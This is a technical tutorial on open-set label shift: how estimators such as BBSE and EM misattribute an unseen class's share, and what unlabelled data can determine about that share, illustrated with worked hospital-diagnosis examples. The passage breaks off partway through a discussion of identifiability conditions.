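# Open-set label shift: estimating class shares when deployment data contains a class absent from training

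## How a new class differs from a change in class shares

In open-set label shift, the classes a classifier was trained on become more or less common after deployment, and a class absent from the training data may also appear. The usual example is a hospital that trains a classifier on past patients' records, each with a doctor's diagnosis, and uses it to assign every new patient one of the diseases in those records. The prevalence of these diseases changes over time, and statisticians have reliable ways to correct for that. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), who introduced the problem in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, ask what happens when a new disease like COVID-19 arrives at the same time. The classifier has no label for the new disease, so it assigns every patient who has it to an old one, and the hospital sees only that its mix of predicted diagnoses has changed.

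The source data are the labelled records used to train the classifier, and they contain only known classes. The target data are the unlabelled cases it classifies in deployment. Someone monitoring the classifier has both, and wants to know how much of the difference between them comes from changes in the prevalence of known diseases and how much comes from a disease nobody has labelled.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) defines label shift as a change in the class shares p(y) that leaves the class-conditional distribution p(x|y) unchanged. This is the distribution of inputs x within a class y, such as the range of chest X-rays found among pneumonia patients and how often each sort occurs. In the paper's example, a clinic trains a pneumonia classifier in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January,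 the classifier labels 5% of patients positive. An outbreak has raised the number of pneumonia patients, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before. The assumption that p(x|y) stays the same is most plausible where the class causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms.

Under label shift, the probability of the disease given the symptom changes. Suppose that 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do. If the prevalence of pneumonia is 0.1%, a coughing patient has about a 0.8% chance of having it. If the prevalence rises to 5%, the chance is about 30%, even though the two coughing rates are the same. A classifier trained at the lower prevalence is then out of date, and correcting it requires the new class shares. Lipton and colleagues' method for estimating those shares requires every class in the target data to occur in the source data too, a condition that a new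 disease violates.

### The definition

Number the known classes 1 to k and give the new class the number k + 1. Write p for the source distribution and q for the target distribution. The definition by Garg and colleagues then consists of these conditions:

- p(x|j) = q(x|j) for every known class j, so that known classes keep their look;
- p(k+1) = 0, so that the new class is absent from the source data;
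- p(j) ≥ c for every known class j and some c > 0, so that the source data contain examples of each.

The definition lets the shares of the known classes change by any amount and sets no condition on what the new class looks like. It also allows the new class's share to be zero, whereas the survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) requires it to be positive. Allowing zero is more useful for monitoring, because the purpose is partly to find out whether a new class exists.

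The "new class" may include several classes. *Unknown-Aware Domain Adversarial Learning for Open-Set Domain Adaptation* (2022) merges all unseen classes into one because the learner knows nothing about any of them, and Garg and colleagues do the same in their experiments. A hospital that encountered two new diseases at once would get a single estimate of their combined share.

Under these conditions the target data are a mixture, a weighted sum of the known class-conditional distributions and one new component:

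q(x) = q(1) p(x|1) + … + q(k) p(x|k) + q(k+1) q(x|k+1)

The unlabelled target data give an estimate of the left-hand side of the equation, and the source data give estimates of p(x|1) to p(x|k). The k + 1 shares, which must add up to one, and the whole distribution of the new class are still unknown. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that more than one set of shares can satisfy the equation unless further assumptions hold.

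Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of cases from two classes, A and B. In deployment, 50% of cases belong to A, 30% to B and 20% to a class that was absent from the training data.

| Class | Share of source data | Share of target data | Share among known target cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| New | 0 | 0.20 | none |

The new share is 0.20 and the known share is 0.80. Class A makes up half of the data both before and after, so a monitor who tracked A alone would notice nothing. Relative to B, however, A has grown from one to one to five to three. Grouping the known classes together brings out the two changes separately:

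q(x) = 0.80 × [0.625 p(x|A) + 0.375 p(x|B)] + 0.20 q(x|new)

The numbers inside the brackets reflect the label shift among the known classes, and the 0.80 and 0.20 outside them reflect the arrival of the new class.

### Two older problems as special cases

If the new class's share is zero, the last term of the mixture drops out, leaving ordinary label shift. In the example, the target data would then contain A and B with shares of 0.625 and 0.375, and label shift methods would apply unchanged.

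With only one known class (k = 1), the problem becomes positive-unlabelled (PU) learning. The learner has labelled examples of one class, the "positives", and an unlabelled mixture of positives and everything else. Because there is no second known class, the only unknown share is the split between known and new. Liu, Liu and colleagues give an example from ecology. Field surveys confirm places where a species lives, while a sample of the wider region contains unlabelled places with and without the species.

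Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, distinguish two ways such data arise. In the single-training-set scenario, there is one sample, and only some of its positives are labelled. For example, clicks on a website's advertisements show some of the ones a user likes, but the user may also like some they did not click. In the case-control scenario, there are two independent samples, one containing only positives and the other unlabelled. This scenario matches a deployed classifier, whose source data were collected before the target data. The formulas differ between the two scenarios, so a method or software written for one may need converting before it gives the right share in the other.

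Most PU methods also assume that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. In the case-control scenario, this corresponds to the condition that p(x|y) stays fixed. The assumption can fail in practice. Bekker and Davis point out that whether a sick person visits a doctor depends on the severity of their symptoms and their socioeconomic status. Diagnosed patients may therefore differ from the wider population with the same disease.

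The meaning of alpha varies between papers. Bekker and Davis use it for the share of the positive class, which is the known share, while *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) uses it for the share of the new class. In the example above, alpha would be 0.80 in the first paper and 0.20 in the second.

### Estimating shares and classifying cases

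Garg and colleagues aim to estimate the share of every class in the target data, including the new one, and to train a classifier with k + 1 labels that works on the target data. A hospital can plan its beds from the shares, but diagnosing a single patient takes the classifier. Sanderson and Scott (2013) had posed both tasks nearly a decade earlier, in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, before the setting had its present name. They distinguish their "reject" label from classification with a reject option, an older idea in which the classifier abstains on cases near the border between two known classes. A patient who could equally well have A or B is such a case, but may not have a new disease.

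The two tasks are connected because the shares determine the best possible classifier. Suppose a pattern on a scan occurs in 4% of A cases, 2% of B cases and 3.6% of all target cases. If the shares of A and B are 0.50 and 0.30, A and B cases with the pattern make up 0.50 × 4% + 0.30 × 2% = 2.6% of all target cases. The remaining 1.0% must come from the new class. The probability that a patient with this pattern belongs to the new class is therefore 1.0/3.6, or about 28%, compared with about 56% for A and 17% for B. Repeating the subtraction for every input recovers the entire distribution of the new class, and with it the probabilities for every case. Any error in the shares carries over into every probability.

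Counting predicted labels is a poor way to estimate a class's share. In this example, a classifier that picks the most probable class would assign every patient with this pattern to A, although more than a quarter of them have the new disease. This is the right decision for each patient, but it makes the count for the new disease too low unless errors elsewhere offset it.

### Out-of-distribution detection and open-set domain adaptation

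Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection also deals with inputs that a classifier was not built for, and people monitoring a classifier often try it first. In the usual formulation, set out in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), a function S(x) gives each input a score, and a threshold on the score determines whether the input counts as in-distribution or out-of-distribution. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) classifies this as a train-then-test problem, in which the developer builds the detector first and unfamiliar cases arrive later, one at a time. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes newer detectors that use vision-language models such as CLIP, which match images with text. These detectors need only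 a list of the known classes in words, with few training images or none, but they still classify each image separately.

Open-set label shift differs in that the learner has a whole unlabelled sample containing the new class. This difference matters when estimating a class's share. Suppose a detector flags 5% of known cases and 60% of new ones. In the running example, where 20% of the target data is new, it would flag 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 60% = 16% of the target data. With no new class present, it would still flag 5%. Held-out source data can be used to measure the 5% false-alarm rate but not the 60% detection rate, because they contain no new cases. The flagged fraction alone therefore does not give the new class's share.

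Researchers in this area use terms loosely, so a method's name is a poor guide to the data it requires. For example, Yang and colleagues place open-set recognition (rejecting unknown classes while classifying the known ones correctly) among the train-then-test problems, but Chaudhari and colleagues describe it as having access to unlabelled target data.

Open-set domain adaptation uses target data, and open-set label shift is one version of it. The general problem specifies which classes occur but not how the data change. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) defines it by requiring that the source and target label sets differ but share at least one class. Panareda Busto and Gall (2017) allowed unknown classes in both the source and target data. *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Saito, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2018) and *Open Set Domain Adaptation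 for Image and Action Recognition* (Panareda Busto, Iqbal and Gall, 2019) treat the case where only the target data contain unknown classes. In benchmarks for these methods, the source images may be photographs and the target images sketches, so the known classes look entirely different in the two sets.

Garg and colleagues object that there is no provably right answer without assumptions about how the known classes shift and how the new class relates to them. Fixing p(x|y) supplies the first assumption but excludes situations that occur in practice. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of tissue slides from hospitals in different places, where known tumour types may look different from those in the source data when a new type appears. They call any change in the distribution of the known classes background shift, which includes both label shift and changes in appearance.

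### Confusion matrices and domain discriminators

Estimation methods often use two tools, a confusion matrix and a domain discriminator. A confusion matrix records, for each true class, the rates at which a classifier predicts each label. If it labels 90% of A cases as A and 10% as B, those rates form the column for A. The columns for A and B can be measured on held-out source data, and under label shift the same rates hold in the target data, because they depend only on p(x|y) and the fixed classifier. The new class also has a column, because the classifier labels its members A or B at some rates, but there are no source data from which to measure them. A domain discriminator is a second classifier, trained without class labels to tell source cases from target cases. Suppose it is trained on equally many of each, and that A, B and the new class never resemble one another. Class A is equally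 common in the source and target data, so an ideal discriminator gives an A case a probability of 0.5 of coming from the target data. For a B case the probability is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.50) = 0.375, and for a new case it is 1, because no source case looks like it. The discriminator's output therefore reflects both label shift and the new class. Garg and colleagues note that the standard way of using a discriminator in PU learning assumes no label shift among the known classes. The running example violates this assumption, which is why A and B cases receive different probabilities.

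## What ordinary label-shift estimators report when a new class is present

Most label-shift estimators are closed-set, meaning they assume that every target case belongs to a known class. When a new class appears, they assign its cases to the known classes and return shares that still add up to one. Garg and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that these techniques fail when an unseen class is present. The output doesn't show that the estimates are wrong, but a short calculation gives the size and direction of the error.

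### Black Box Shift Estimation

Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), from Lipton and colleagues, uses only a classifier's predictions. It corrects the shares of predicted labels for the classifier's measured error rates. A developer trains a classifier on half of the source data and runs it on the other half to measure the confusion matrix C, which has one column for each known class. The developer then runs the classifier on the target data and records m, the share of cases that get each label.

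Under label shift the rates in C also hold in the target data, so each predicted share is a sum over the classes, with each class contributing its rate times its target share q:

C q = m

There are k known classes and k labels, so these are k equations in k unknowns, and the solution is q = C⁻¹m.

Suppose the classifier labels 90% of A cases as A and 10% as B, and labels 20% of B cases as A and 80% as B. If the target data contain only A and B, solving the equations gives

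share of A = (predicted share of A − 0.2) / 0.7

When A makes up 62.5% of the target data and B 37.5%, the classifier labels 63.75% of cases as A, and the formula returns 62.5%. The correction matters more when A is rare. With no A cases, the classifier would still label 20% of cases as A, and the formula would correct this to zero.

BBSE needs only an invertible C, so the classifier may be biased or badly calibrated, but it can't be one that is unable to tell some of the classes apart. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate then converges to the true shares as both samples grow. Epidemiologists had published a forerunner of the method in 1966, for screening tests. A "soft" version of BBSE averages the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its predicted labels.

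The proof also assumes that the source data contains every target class, and Lipton and colleagues do not work out what BBSE returns when one is missing.

### Where the new class's share goes

Let r be the new class's share of the target data, and let n hold the rates at which the classifier gives each label to new cases. The predicted shares are now m = C q + r n, where q holds the true shares of the known classes and adds up to 1 − r. BBSE still computes C⁻¹m, which comes to

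estimate = q + r C⁻¹n

The vector C⁻¹n is the combination of known classes that would produce the same predicted labels as the new class. In effect, BBSE counts the new cases as that combination.

The estimate adds up to one whatever the value of r, so checking its total will not reveal the new class. The classifier gives every case some label, so each column of C adds up to one. Multiplying a vector by C therefore leaves the vector's total unchanged, and so does multiplying by C⁻¹. Since the entries of n add up to one, those of C⁻¹n do too, and the estimate's total is (1 − r) + r = 1. The same argument covers the soft version, because a classifier's probabilities for a case also add up to one.

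In the running example, A makes up 50% of the target data, B 30% and the new class 20%. Suppose the classifier labels 10% of new-class cases as A and 90% as B. It then labels 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 53% of all target cases as A and 47% as B.

| | A | B | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share of target data | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Share of predicted labels | 0.53 | 0.47 | none | 1 |
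| BBSE estimate | 0.471 | 0.529 | none | 1 |

BBSE overstates B's share by 0.229, which is more than the new class's entire share, and understates A's by 0.029. This happens because the classifier labels 90% of new cases as B, but only 80% of actual B cases. No mixture of A and B with nonnegative shares would produce such a high rate of B labels, so BBSE counts the new cases as 114% B and −14% A.

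The estimate also gets the direction of the label shift wrong. A and B were equally common in the source data, and the estimate implies that B is now slightly more common than A. In fact, A has grown to 62.5% of the cases from the known classes. The raw share of cases predicted as A, 53%, is closer to that figure than the corrected estimate is.

More data would not help. With 10,000 target cases and an exactly measured confusion matrix, the 95% confidence interval for B would run from about 0.515 to 0.543, but B's true share is 0.30. A better classifier would not help much either. One that never confused A with B, but treated new cases as before, would still give estimates of 0.52 for A and 0.48 for B.

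Lipton and colleagues also propose a test for label shift, which compares the predicted shares in the source and target data. In the running example, the classifier labels 55% of source cases as A, and the target figure differs by only two percentage points. The effects of the label shift and the new class can even cancel exactly. If the new class had a share of 16.3%, and A and B kept their ratio of five to three, the classifier would also label 55% of target cases as A. There would be no difference for the test to detect, and BBSE would return equal shares for A and B, although about one case in six belonged to the new class.

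Wrong shares lead to wrong decisions about individual cases, because developers use the ratio of each class's target share to its source share to retrain the classifier or adjust its probabilities. Suppose the original classifier assigns a case equal probabilities of A and B. Between A and B alone, the correct adjustment raises the probability of A to 62.5%. Adjusting with BBSE's shares lowers it to 47.1%, so the predicted class is B instead of A.

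Garg and colleagues point out that applying BBSE to the known cases alone is circular. The monitor would first have to pick those cases out of the target data, and doing that well requires the shares that BBSE is supposed to estimate.

### Where trained classifiers put unseen classes

The harm from a new class depends on n, the rates at which the classifier gives each known label to cases from the new class. Researchers can study these rates by withholding a class from training. In 2022, Garg and colleagues withheld classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and made them about 22% of the target data. A classifier with no adaptation was right on 87.0% of the known cases but only 67.1% of all cases, since any label it gave a new case was wrong. These figures don't show which known labels the classifier gave the new images.

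In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) studied this question using CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-ray images from 65,240 patients. They treated three common findings (consolidation, pleural effusion and an enlarged heart) as seen diseases, and six others, including fractures and collapsed lungs, as unseen. They trained one model only on images without the six unseen diseases, and a control model on all the images with all the labels. The test set contained 500 X-ray studies, labelled by a majority vote of radiologists.

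The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well each model separated images showing any disease from images showing none. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. On images with only unseen diseases, the control model scored 0.957 and the restricted model 0.937. On images with only seen diseases, they scored about the same, at 0.962 and 0.968. Shi and colleagues conclude that models tend to mistake unseen diseases for "no disease".

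The drop is modest, and the paper reports its size inconsistently. In a separate comparison of the same two models, it is 0.035 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.059). The AUC also does not give n, because it describes only how a model ranks images, and the fraction of unseen-disease images that the model calls healthy also depends on the threshold the developer chooses. The models could give one image several labels, unlike the classifier in the running example, and the study covers only six unseen diseases from one dataset.

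Another model was trained on data that included images of the six diseases but not the diseases' names. It matched the control, at 0.957. The images were still labelled as not healthy, which seems to have been enough for the model to recognise them as abnormal. For a truly new disease, the training data would contain no such images.

If new diseases do tend to be classified as "no disease", an outbreak of one would lower BBSE's estimate of the share of patients who are ill. Suppose that B in the running example stands for healthy patients. Then 70% of patients are ill, 50% with A and 20% with the new disease, but BBSE estimates 47%.

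### Maximum-likelihood estimation

The main alternative to BBSE is maximum-likelihood estimation, which looks for the shares that make the target data most probable. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, trace its use for label shift to Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, who in 2002 computed the estimate with an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. The algorithm starts from the source shares and alternates two steps:

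1. For each target case, multiply the classifier's probability for each class by the ratio of that class's current estimated share to its source share. Rescale the results so that they add up to one.
2. Average these adjusted probabilities over all target cases to get the next estimate of the shares.

Suppose A and B were equally common in the source data, and the current estimate is 40% A and 60% B. If the classifier assigns a case probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the products are 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48. The adjusted probabilities are therefore equal, and the case counts half towards each class. The algorithm stops when the shares no longer change.

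These steps cannot assign a share to a new class. Each case's probabilities add up to one over the known classes, even if the case belongs to none of them, so the average over cases also adds up to one over those classes. Likelihood methods such as that of Liu and colleagues avoid this by giving the new class its own share.

EM uses the classifier's probabilities directly, so it needs a calibrated classifier. A classifier is calibrated if, among source cases with the same predicted probabilities, the classes occur in those proportions. In experiments by Garg and colleagues (2020) on synthetic data and two sets of small images, calibrated maximum likelihood had a mean squared error two to ten times lower than that of BBSE, depending on the size of the shift. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) reported lower errors than EM for its method,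 LEIP, which also assumes a fixed set of classes. None of these comparisons included a new class. Developers can calibrate only on source data, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier may give a case from the new class a 98% probability of being B.

Each set of shares for the known classes implies a distribution of classifier outputs. The 2020 paper shows that, with unlimited target data and a calibrated classifier, maximum likelihood picks the shares whose implied distribution has the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the actual distribution. The KL divergence is the average, over target cases, of the logarithm of the ratio of an output's actual probability to its implied probability. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

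If all target cases belong to known classes, the divergence is zero at the true shares. If there is a new class, usually no mixture of known classes brings the divergence to zero, and maximum likelihood returns the closest mixture, whose shares may be far from the true ones. When the classifier outputs only a predicted label, maximum likelihood agrees with BBSE whenever BBSE's shares are all non-negative, because those shares exactly reproduce the frequencies of the predicted labels. In the running example, it would also give 0.471 and 0.529.

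Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves a limit on the damage that a new class can do to maximum likelihood. The analysis treats new cases as contamination and asks how well the method recovers the shares among known cases, which are 0.625 and 0.375 in the running example. Add up the absolute errors in these shares and square the total. If the classifier's probabilities are exact, then with high probability the result is at most

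(r + sampling term) / c

The bound holds whatever the new class looks like. The constant c depends on how different the known classes are from one another, and the sampling term is roughly k log(N/k)/N for N target cases.

Lecestre notes that contamination does little extra harm as long as r is small compared with the sampling term, which is about 0.007 for ten classes and 10,000 target cases. The bound is weak for a new class with a share of 0.20. Even with c equal to 1, it would allow a total error of 0.45, compared with 0.31 in the running example. The example's error is proportional to r if A and B keep their ratio, so a new class with a share of 1% would cause a total error of only about 0.015. The bound applies to proportions among the known classes and does not estimate r.

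### Signs that a class is missing

A negative share in BBSE's output is one warning sign. It can occur when C⁻¹n has a negative entry. The entry for A is negative in the running example, but A was common enough there that its estimated share stayed positive. Suppose instead that A makes up 5% of the target data, B 35% and the new class 60%. The classifier then labels 17.5% of cases as A. This is less than the 20% it would label A if every case were B, so BBSE returns −0.036 for A and 1.036 for B.

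Standard practice can hide this sign. Before retraining a classifier, Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, because a negative weight would reward the classifier for its errors. They attribute such weights to classes that are rare in the target data, which is often correct. In the example, with 1,000 target cases, the estimate for a class that is truly absent has a standard error of about 0.018, so −0.036 is two standard errors below zero, which could still be chance. With 10,000 cases it would be more than six standard errors below zero, and rarity would no longer explain it. Maximum likelihood does not allow negative shares and would return 0 for A and 1 for B. A monitor should therefore check BBSE's unclipped solution.

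Many new classes never produce a negative share. Suppose the classifier labelled 55% of cases from the new class as A, and this rate was halfway between its rates for true A and true B cases. Then C⁻¹n would be half A and half B, and BBSE would split the new-class cases evenly between A and B, however many there were.

Another sign is that even the best mixture of known classes doesn't fit the classifier's outputs. BBSE cannot reveal this misfit, because it has k equations and k unknowns and can always fit them exactly. But as Garg and colleagues pointed out in 2020, the label-shift equation holds for any summary of the input, not only for the predicted label. A monitor can therefore sort cases by the classifier's score into more bins than there are classes, and use the extra equations to check the fit. The next example uses three bins, for high-confidence predictions of A, uncertain predictions,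 and high-confidence predictions of B.

| | Confident A | Unsure | Confident B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cases | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B cases | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| New cases | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Target data | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Best mixture of A and B | 0.467 | 0.20 | 0.333 |

A and B each have 20% of their cases in the middle bin, so every mixture of them does too. The target data have 28% there. Among 500 target cases, about 140 would fall in the middle bin, while a mixture of A and B would put about 100 there, with a standard deviation of about 9. The difference is strong evidence of a problem if the developer has measured the rates for A and B accurately.

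The best mixture, which is the maximum-likelihood solution, is 0.611 A and 0.389 B. These values happen to be close to the true shares among known cases because this new class resembles A and B equally. The estimated ratio of A to B is therefore nearly correct here, but the only sign that a fifth of the cases are new is the mixture's misfit.

Different new-class shares can produce a misfit of the same size. The excess of 0.08 in the middle bin is the new share times the difference between the new class's rate in that bin and 0.20, or 0.20 × (0.60 − 0.20). A new share of 0.10 would produce the same excess if every new case fell in the middle bin. The same excess can also arise without a new class. Suppose A made up 62.5% of the target data. If poorer images made the classifier unsure about 33% of A cases instead of 20%, the middle bin would again hold 28%.

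To test whether p(x|y) has stayed fixed, Lipton and colleagues suggest a check that needs no bins. It reweights the source cases to match the estimated shares, then compares their features with those of the target cases using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. If label shift holds, the remaining difference should be no larger than sampling error can explain. A larger difference could mean that p(x|y) has changed, but a new class can also cause one.

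Features from inside a network may be more useful than its final outputs for recognising a new class. In the X-ray study, Shi and colleagues used a small set of labelled examples to train a second classifier to recognise unseen diseases from what the restricted model had computed. Its AUC was 0.870 with the model's second-to-last layer and 0.851 with its final outputs. Richer features have more dimensions, however, and Lipton and colleagues cite earlier work showing that tests comparing two samples become much weaker as the number of dimensions grows.

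The bin check can miss a new class completely. Suppose the classifier puts 40% of new cases in the "confident A" bin, 20% in the middle bin and 40% in the "confident B" bin. An equal mixture of A and B would give exactly these rates. The target data then have 46%, 20% and 34% of cases in the three bins, which fits 60% A and 40% B perfectly, and no number of target cases would reveal the new class. Even if 25% of new cases fell in the middle bin, the target data would have only 21% there instead of 20%, and a test would need more than 12,000 target cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finer bins or richer features would expose such a class only if they captured some difference between its members and A and B cases.

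## What unlabelled data can and cannot determine about the new share

With unlimited data and every input feature instead of a few bins, a monitor could determine the exact distribution of each known class and of the target data. These distributions would give a lower limit on the new share, but calculating the share itself would require a further assumption.

### Why different new shares fit the same data

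In the running example, suppose someone picks half of the A cases and half of the B cases at random and redefines them as members of the new class. No input has changed, so q(x) is the same as before. The remaining A and B cases also look as they did, so p(x|A) and p(x|B) still match the source data. But the new share has risen from 0.20 to 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.60:

q(x) = 0.25 p(x|A) + 0.15 p(x|B) + 0.60 q′(x|new)

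About 42% of this redefined new class looks like A, 25% looks like B, and 33% looks like the original new class, so two thirds of patients with the new disease would present exactly as patients with A or B do. Open-set label shift allows this because its definition sets no condition on the new class's appearance. A hospital with the original mix of patients and a hospital with this one would produce identically distributed target data, so no method could tell them apart at any sample size.

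In the general form given by Liu and colleagues, every known share is multiplied by the same number ρ between 0 and 1, and a new class with a share of 1 − ρ(1 − r) fits the target data as well as the original new class with its share of r. Halving the known shares corresponds to ρ = 0.5. As ρ approaches zero, the new share approaches one and the distribution of the new class approaches the whole target distribution. Unlabelled data doesn't determine the ratio of the known classes either. Redefining half of the A cases and none of the B cases as new gives shares of 0.25 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.45 for the new class, which changes the ratio of A to B from 5:3 to 5:6.

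### The smallest new share

Cases can also be moved from the new class to the known ones, but only if they look like known cases, so the known share has an upper limit. Suppose there is a single known class, 70% of its members show a certain pattern on a scan, and 58% of target cases show it. If the known share were 0.90, known cases with the pattern would make up 63% of the target data, which is more than the 58% observed. The known share can therefore be at most 0.58/0.70, or about 0.829.

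Every other set of inputs S sets a limit in the same way, and the tightest one applies:

largest known share = lowest value of q(S)/p(S) over all sets S with p(S) > 0

The largest known share that fits the data is the infimum of the ratio of the unlabelled density to the known-class density, a value the ratio may approach without reaching. *DEDPUL* (Ivanov, 2019) explains that every known share from zero up to this maximum also fits, so the new share can be anything from one minus the maximum up to one.

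The true new share may lie above the bottom of the range. Let β be the largest portion of the new class that has the known class's distribution. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, show that the largest known share is (1 − r) + rβ. Subtracting from one gives

smallest new share = r(1 − β)

In the example, suppose the true new share is 0.20 and 10% of new cases show the pattern. If no other pattern gives a lower ratio, β is 10%/70%, or one seventh, and the smallest new share is 0.171.

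With several known classes, their combined contribution must not exceed the target distribution anywhere. The three-bin example from the previous section shows how this works. Write a and b for the shares of A and B:

- confident A: 0.7a + 0.1b ≤ 0.42
- unsure: 0.2a + 0.2b ≤ 0.28
- confident B: 0.1a + 0.7b ≤ 0.30

Adding the first and last lines gives 0.8(a + b) ≤ 0.72, so the known share is at most 0.90. Shares of 0.55 for A and 0.35 for B reach this limit and satisfy the middle constraint. The smallest possible new share is therefore 0.10, half the true value, because in these bins half of the new class looks like an equal mixture of A and B. Finer bins add constraints, so they can raise this minimum but not lower it. For the new class that splits 40%, 20% and 40% across the bins, the minimum is zero, so a test on those bins could never detect it.

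### Testing for a new class and bounding its share

So far the distributions have been known exactly. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, ask what a monitor can conclude from finite samples of one known distribution and of the target data. They start from any rule that flags some cases as possibly new. Suppose the rule leaves a fraction u of known cases unflagged, and a fraction v of target cases. Known cases make up 1 − r of the target data, so unflagged known cases alone make up (1 − r)u of it. This cannot be more than v, and therefore

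r ≥ 1 − v/u

The out-of-distribution detector from the first section flagged 5% of known cases and 16% of the target data. The new share must therefore be at least 1 − 0.84/0.95, or about 0.116, whatever fraction of new-class cases the detector flags, though these two figures do not determine its exact value.

To allow for sampling error, Blanchard and colleagues raise the measured v and lower the measured u by a margin. If the monitor chose the detector beforehand and has 10,000 known and 10,000 target cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.5 percentage points and a lower limit of 0.086 at 95% confidence. With 1,000 of each, the margin is 4.7 points and the limit drops to 0.018. The monitor may also search a family of classifiers for the one that gives the highest limit, but the margin must then be wider. The best classifier would leave unflagged only a region where new cases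 are rarest relative to known ones. If that region is small, u is small too, and the ratio v/u becomes unreliable. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, with a suitable sequence of increasingly rich families, the limit converges to the smallest new share as both samples grow.

A lower limit above zero also lets the monitor conclude, at the stated confidence, that the target data contain something other than the known distribution. With two or more known classes, label shift alone can raise the limit above zero, because a detector that flags B more often than A will flag more cases when B becomes more common. The monitor can guard against this by taking u from the known class with the highest false-alarm rate. The inequality then holds for any mix of known classes, though the limit may be lower than necessary.

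Blanchard and colleagues also prove that no useful upper limit on the new share exists without further assumptions about the distributions, so a monitor can find evidence that a new class is present but can never show that none is. Suppose one known patient in a million has a certain rare finding, and a new disease looks exactly like the known one except that it never produces this finding. With 10,000 cases in each sample, there is about a 98% chance that neither sample contains the finding. The data then look the same whether the new share is zero or 0.9, so any upper limit valid in both cases must nearly always be at least 0.9.

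The theorem does not cover inputs that take only finitely many values, such as a fixed set of bins. When the set of possible inputs is infinite, a corollary states that no estimator of the smallest new share has a guaranteed rate of convergence. For any estimator and any sample sizes, there are distributions on which the estimator's average error exceeds a fixed constant.

### Conditions for one known class

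To get a single value for the new share, a monitor has to assume something about the new class. Blanchard and colleagues assume that it is irreducible, which means that no part of it has the known class's distribution. Formally, there is no β > 0 and no distribution g for which

q(x|new) = β p(x) + (1 − β) g(x)

This rules out the redefined new class with a share of 0.60, which contained part of A and B. If β is zero, r(1 − β) equals r, so the smallest new share is the true one. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, whenever the target and known distributions differ, exactly one new share is compatible with an irreducible new class.

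Equivalently, there must be sets S for which the ratio q(S|new)/p(S) is as close to zero as one likes. This can hold even if the two classes overlap everywhere. Suppose a blood measurement follows a normal distribution in each class, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for the known class and 2 for the new one. Every reading can occur in both classes, but the ratio of new to known density at x is e^(2x−2), which shrinks towards zero as x falls, so the new class is irreducible.

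Small changes to this example break the condition. Ivanov uses Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and thicker tails, again centred two units apart. The ratio never falls below e^(−2), or 0.135, so with a true new share of 0.50, the smallest new share is 0.432. If both classes are instead normal with a mean of 0, and the new one has a standard deviation of 2, the ratio never falls below 0.5 and the smallest new share is half the true one. Irreducibility can therefore depend on the new class's spread and the shape of its tails, and the monitor has no labelled cases from which to measure either.

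The stronger anchor-set condition requires a set S that has positive probability in the known class and zero probability in the new one. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a region in which a case is almost surely from the known class. All target cases in an anchor set are known ones, so q(S) = (1 − r) p(S). If 30% of known patients and 24% of target patients have a finding that the new disease never produces, the known share is 0.24/0.30 = 0.80. The monitor does not need to know in advance which finding this is, because any other set gives a ratio q(S)/p(S) at least as high, so the lowest ratio equals the known share.

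Two normal distributions with different means have no anchor set. In the blood example, readings below −2 are close to one because the new class's density there is less than 0.3% of the known class's. But only 2.3% of known cases have such readings, so an estimate based on them would need a large sample. Yao and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Clayton Scott that convergence can be arbitrarily slow under irreducibility alone. With an anchor set, the error of the estimator from Blanchard and colleagues shrinks roughly as the square root of log(N)/N, where N is the size of the smaller sample. How large N must be for this to help still depends on how common the anchor set is, and 10,000 cases were far too few to use the one-in-a-million finding, which was also an anchor set.

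### Conditions for several known classes

With two or more known classes, the monitor must also determine the share of each. Garg and colleagues give one necessary and two sufficient conditions for a unique solution, first for inputs that take finitely many values. Unique here means that no other solution meets the same condition.

The necessary condition is weak positivity. It requires a set W of inputs such that

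- the new class never occurs in W, so q(W|new) = 0;
- the known distributions are linearly independent on W, meaning that no weighted sum of them is zero throughout W unless all the weights are zero.

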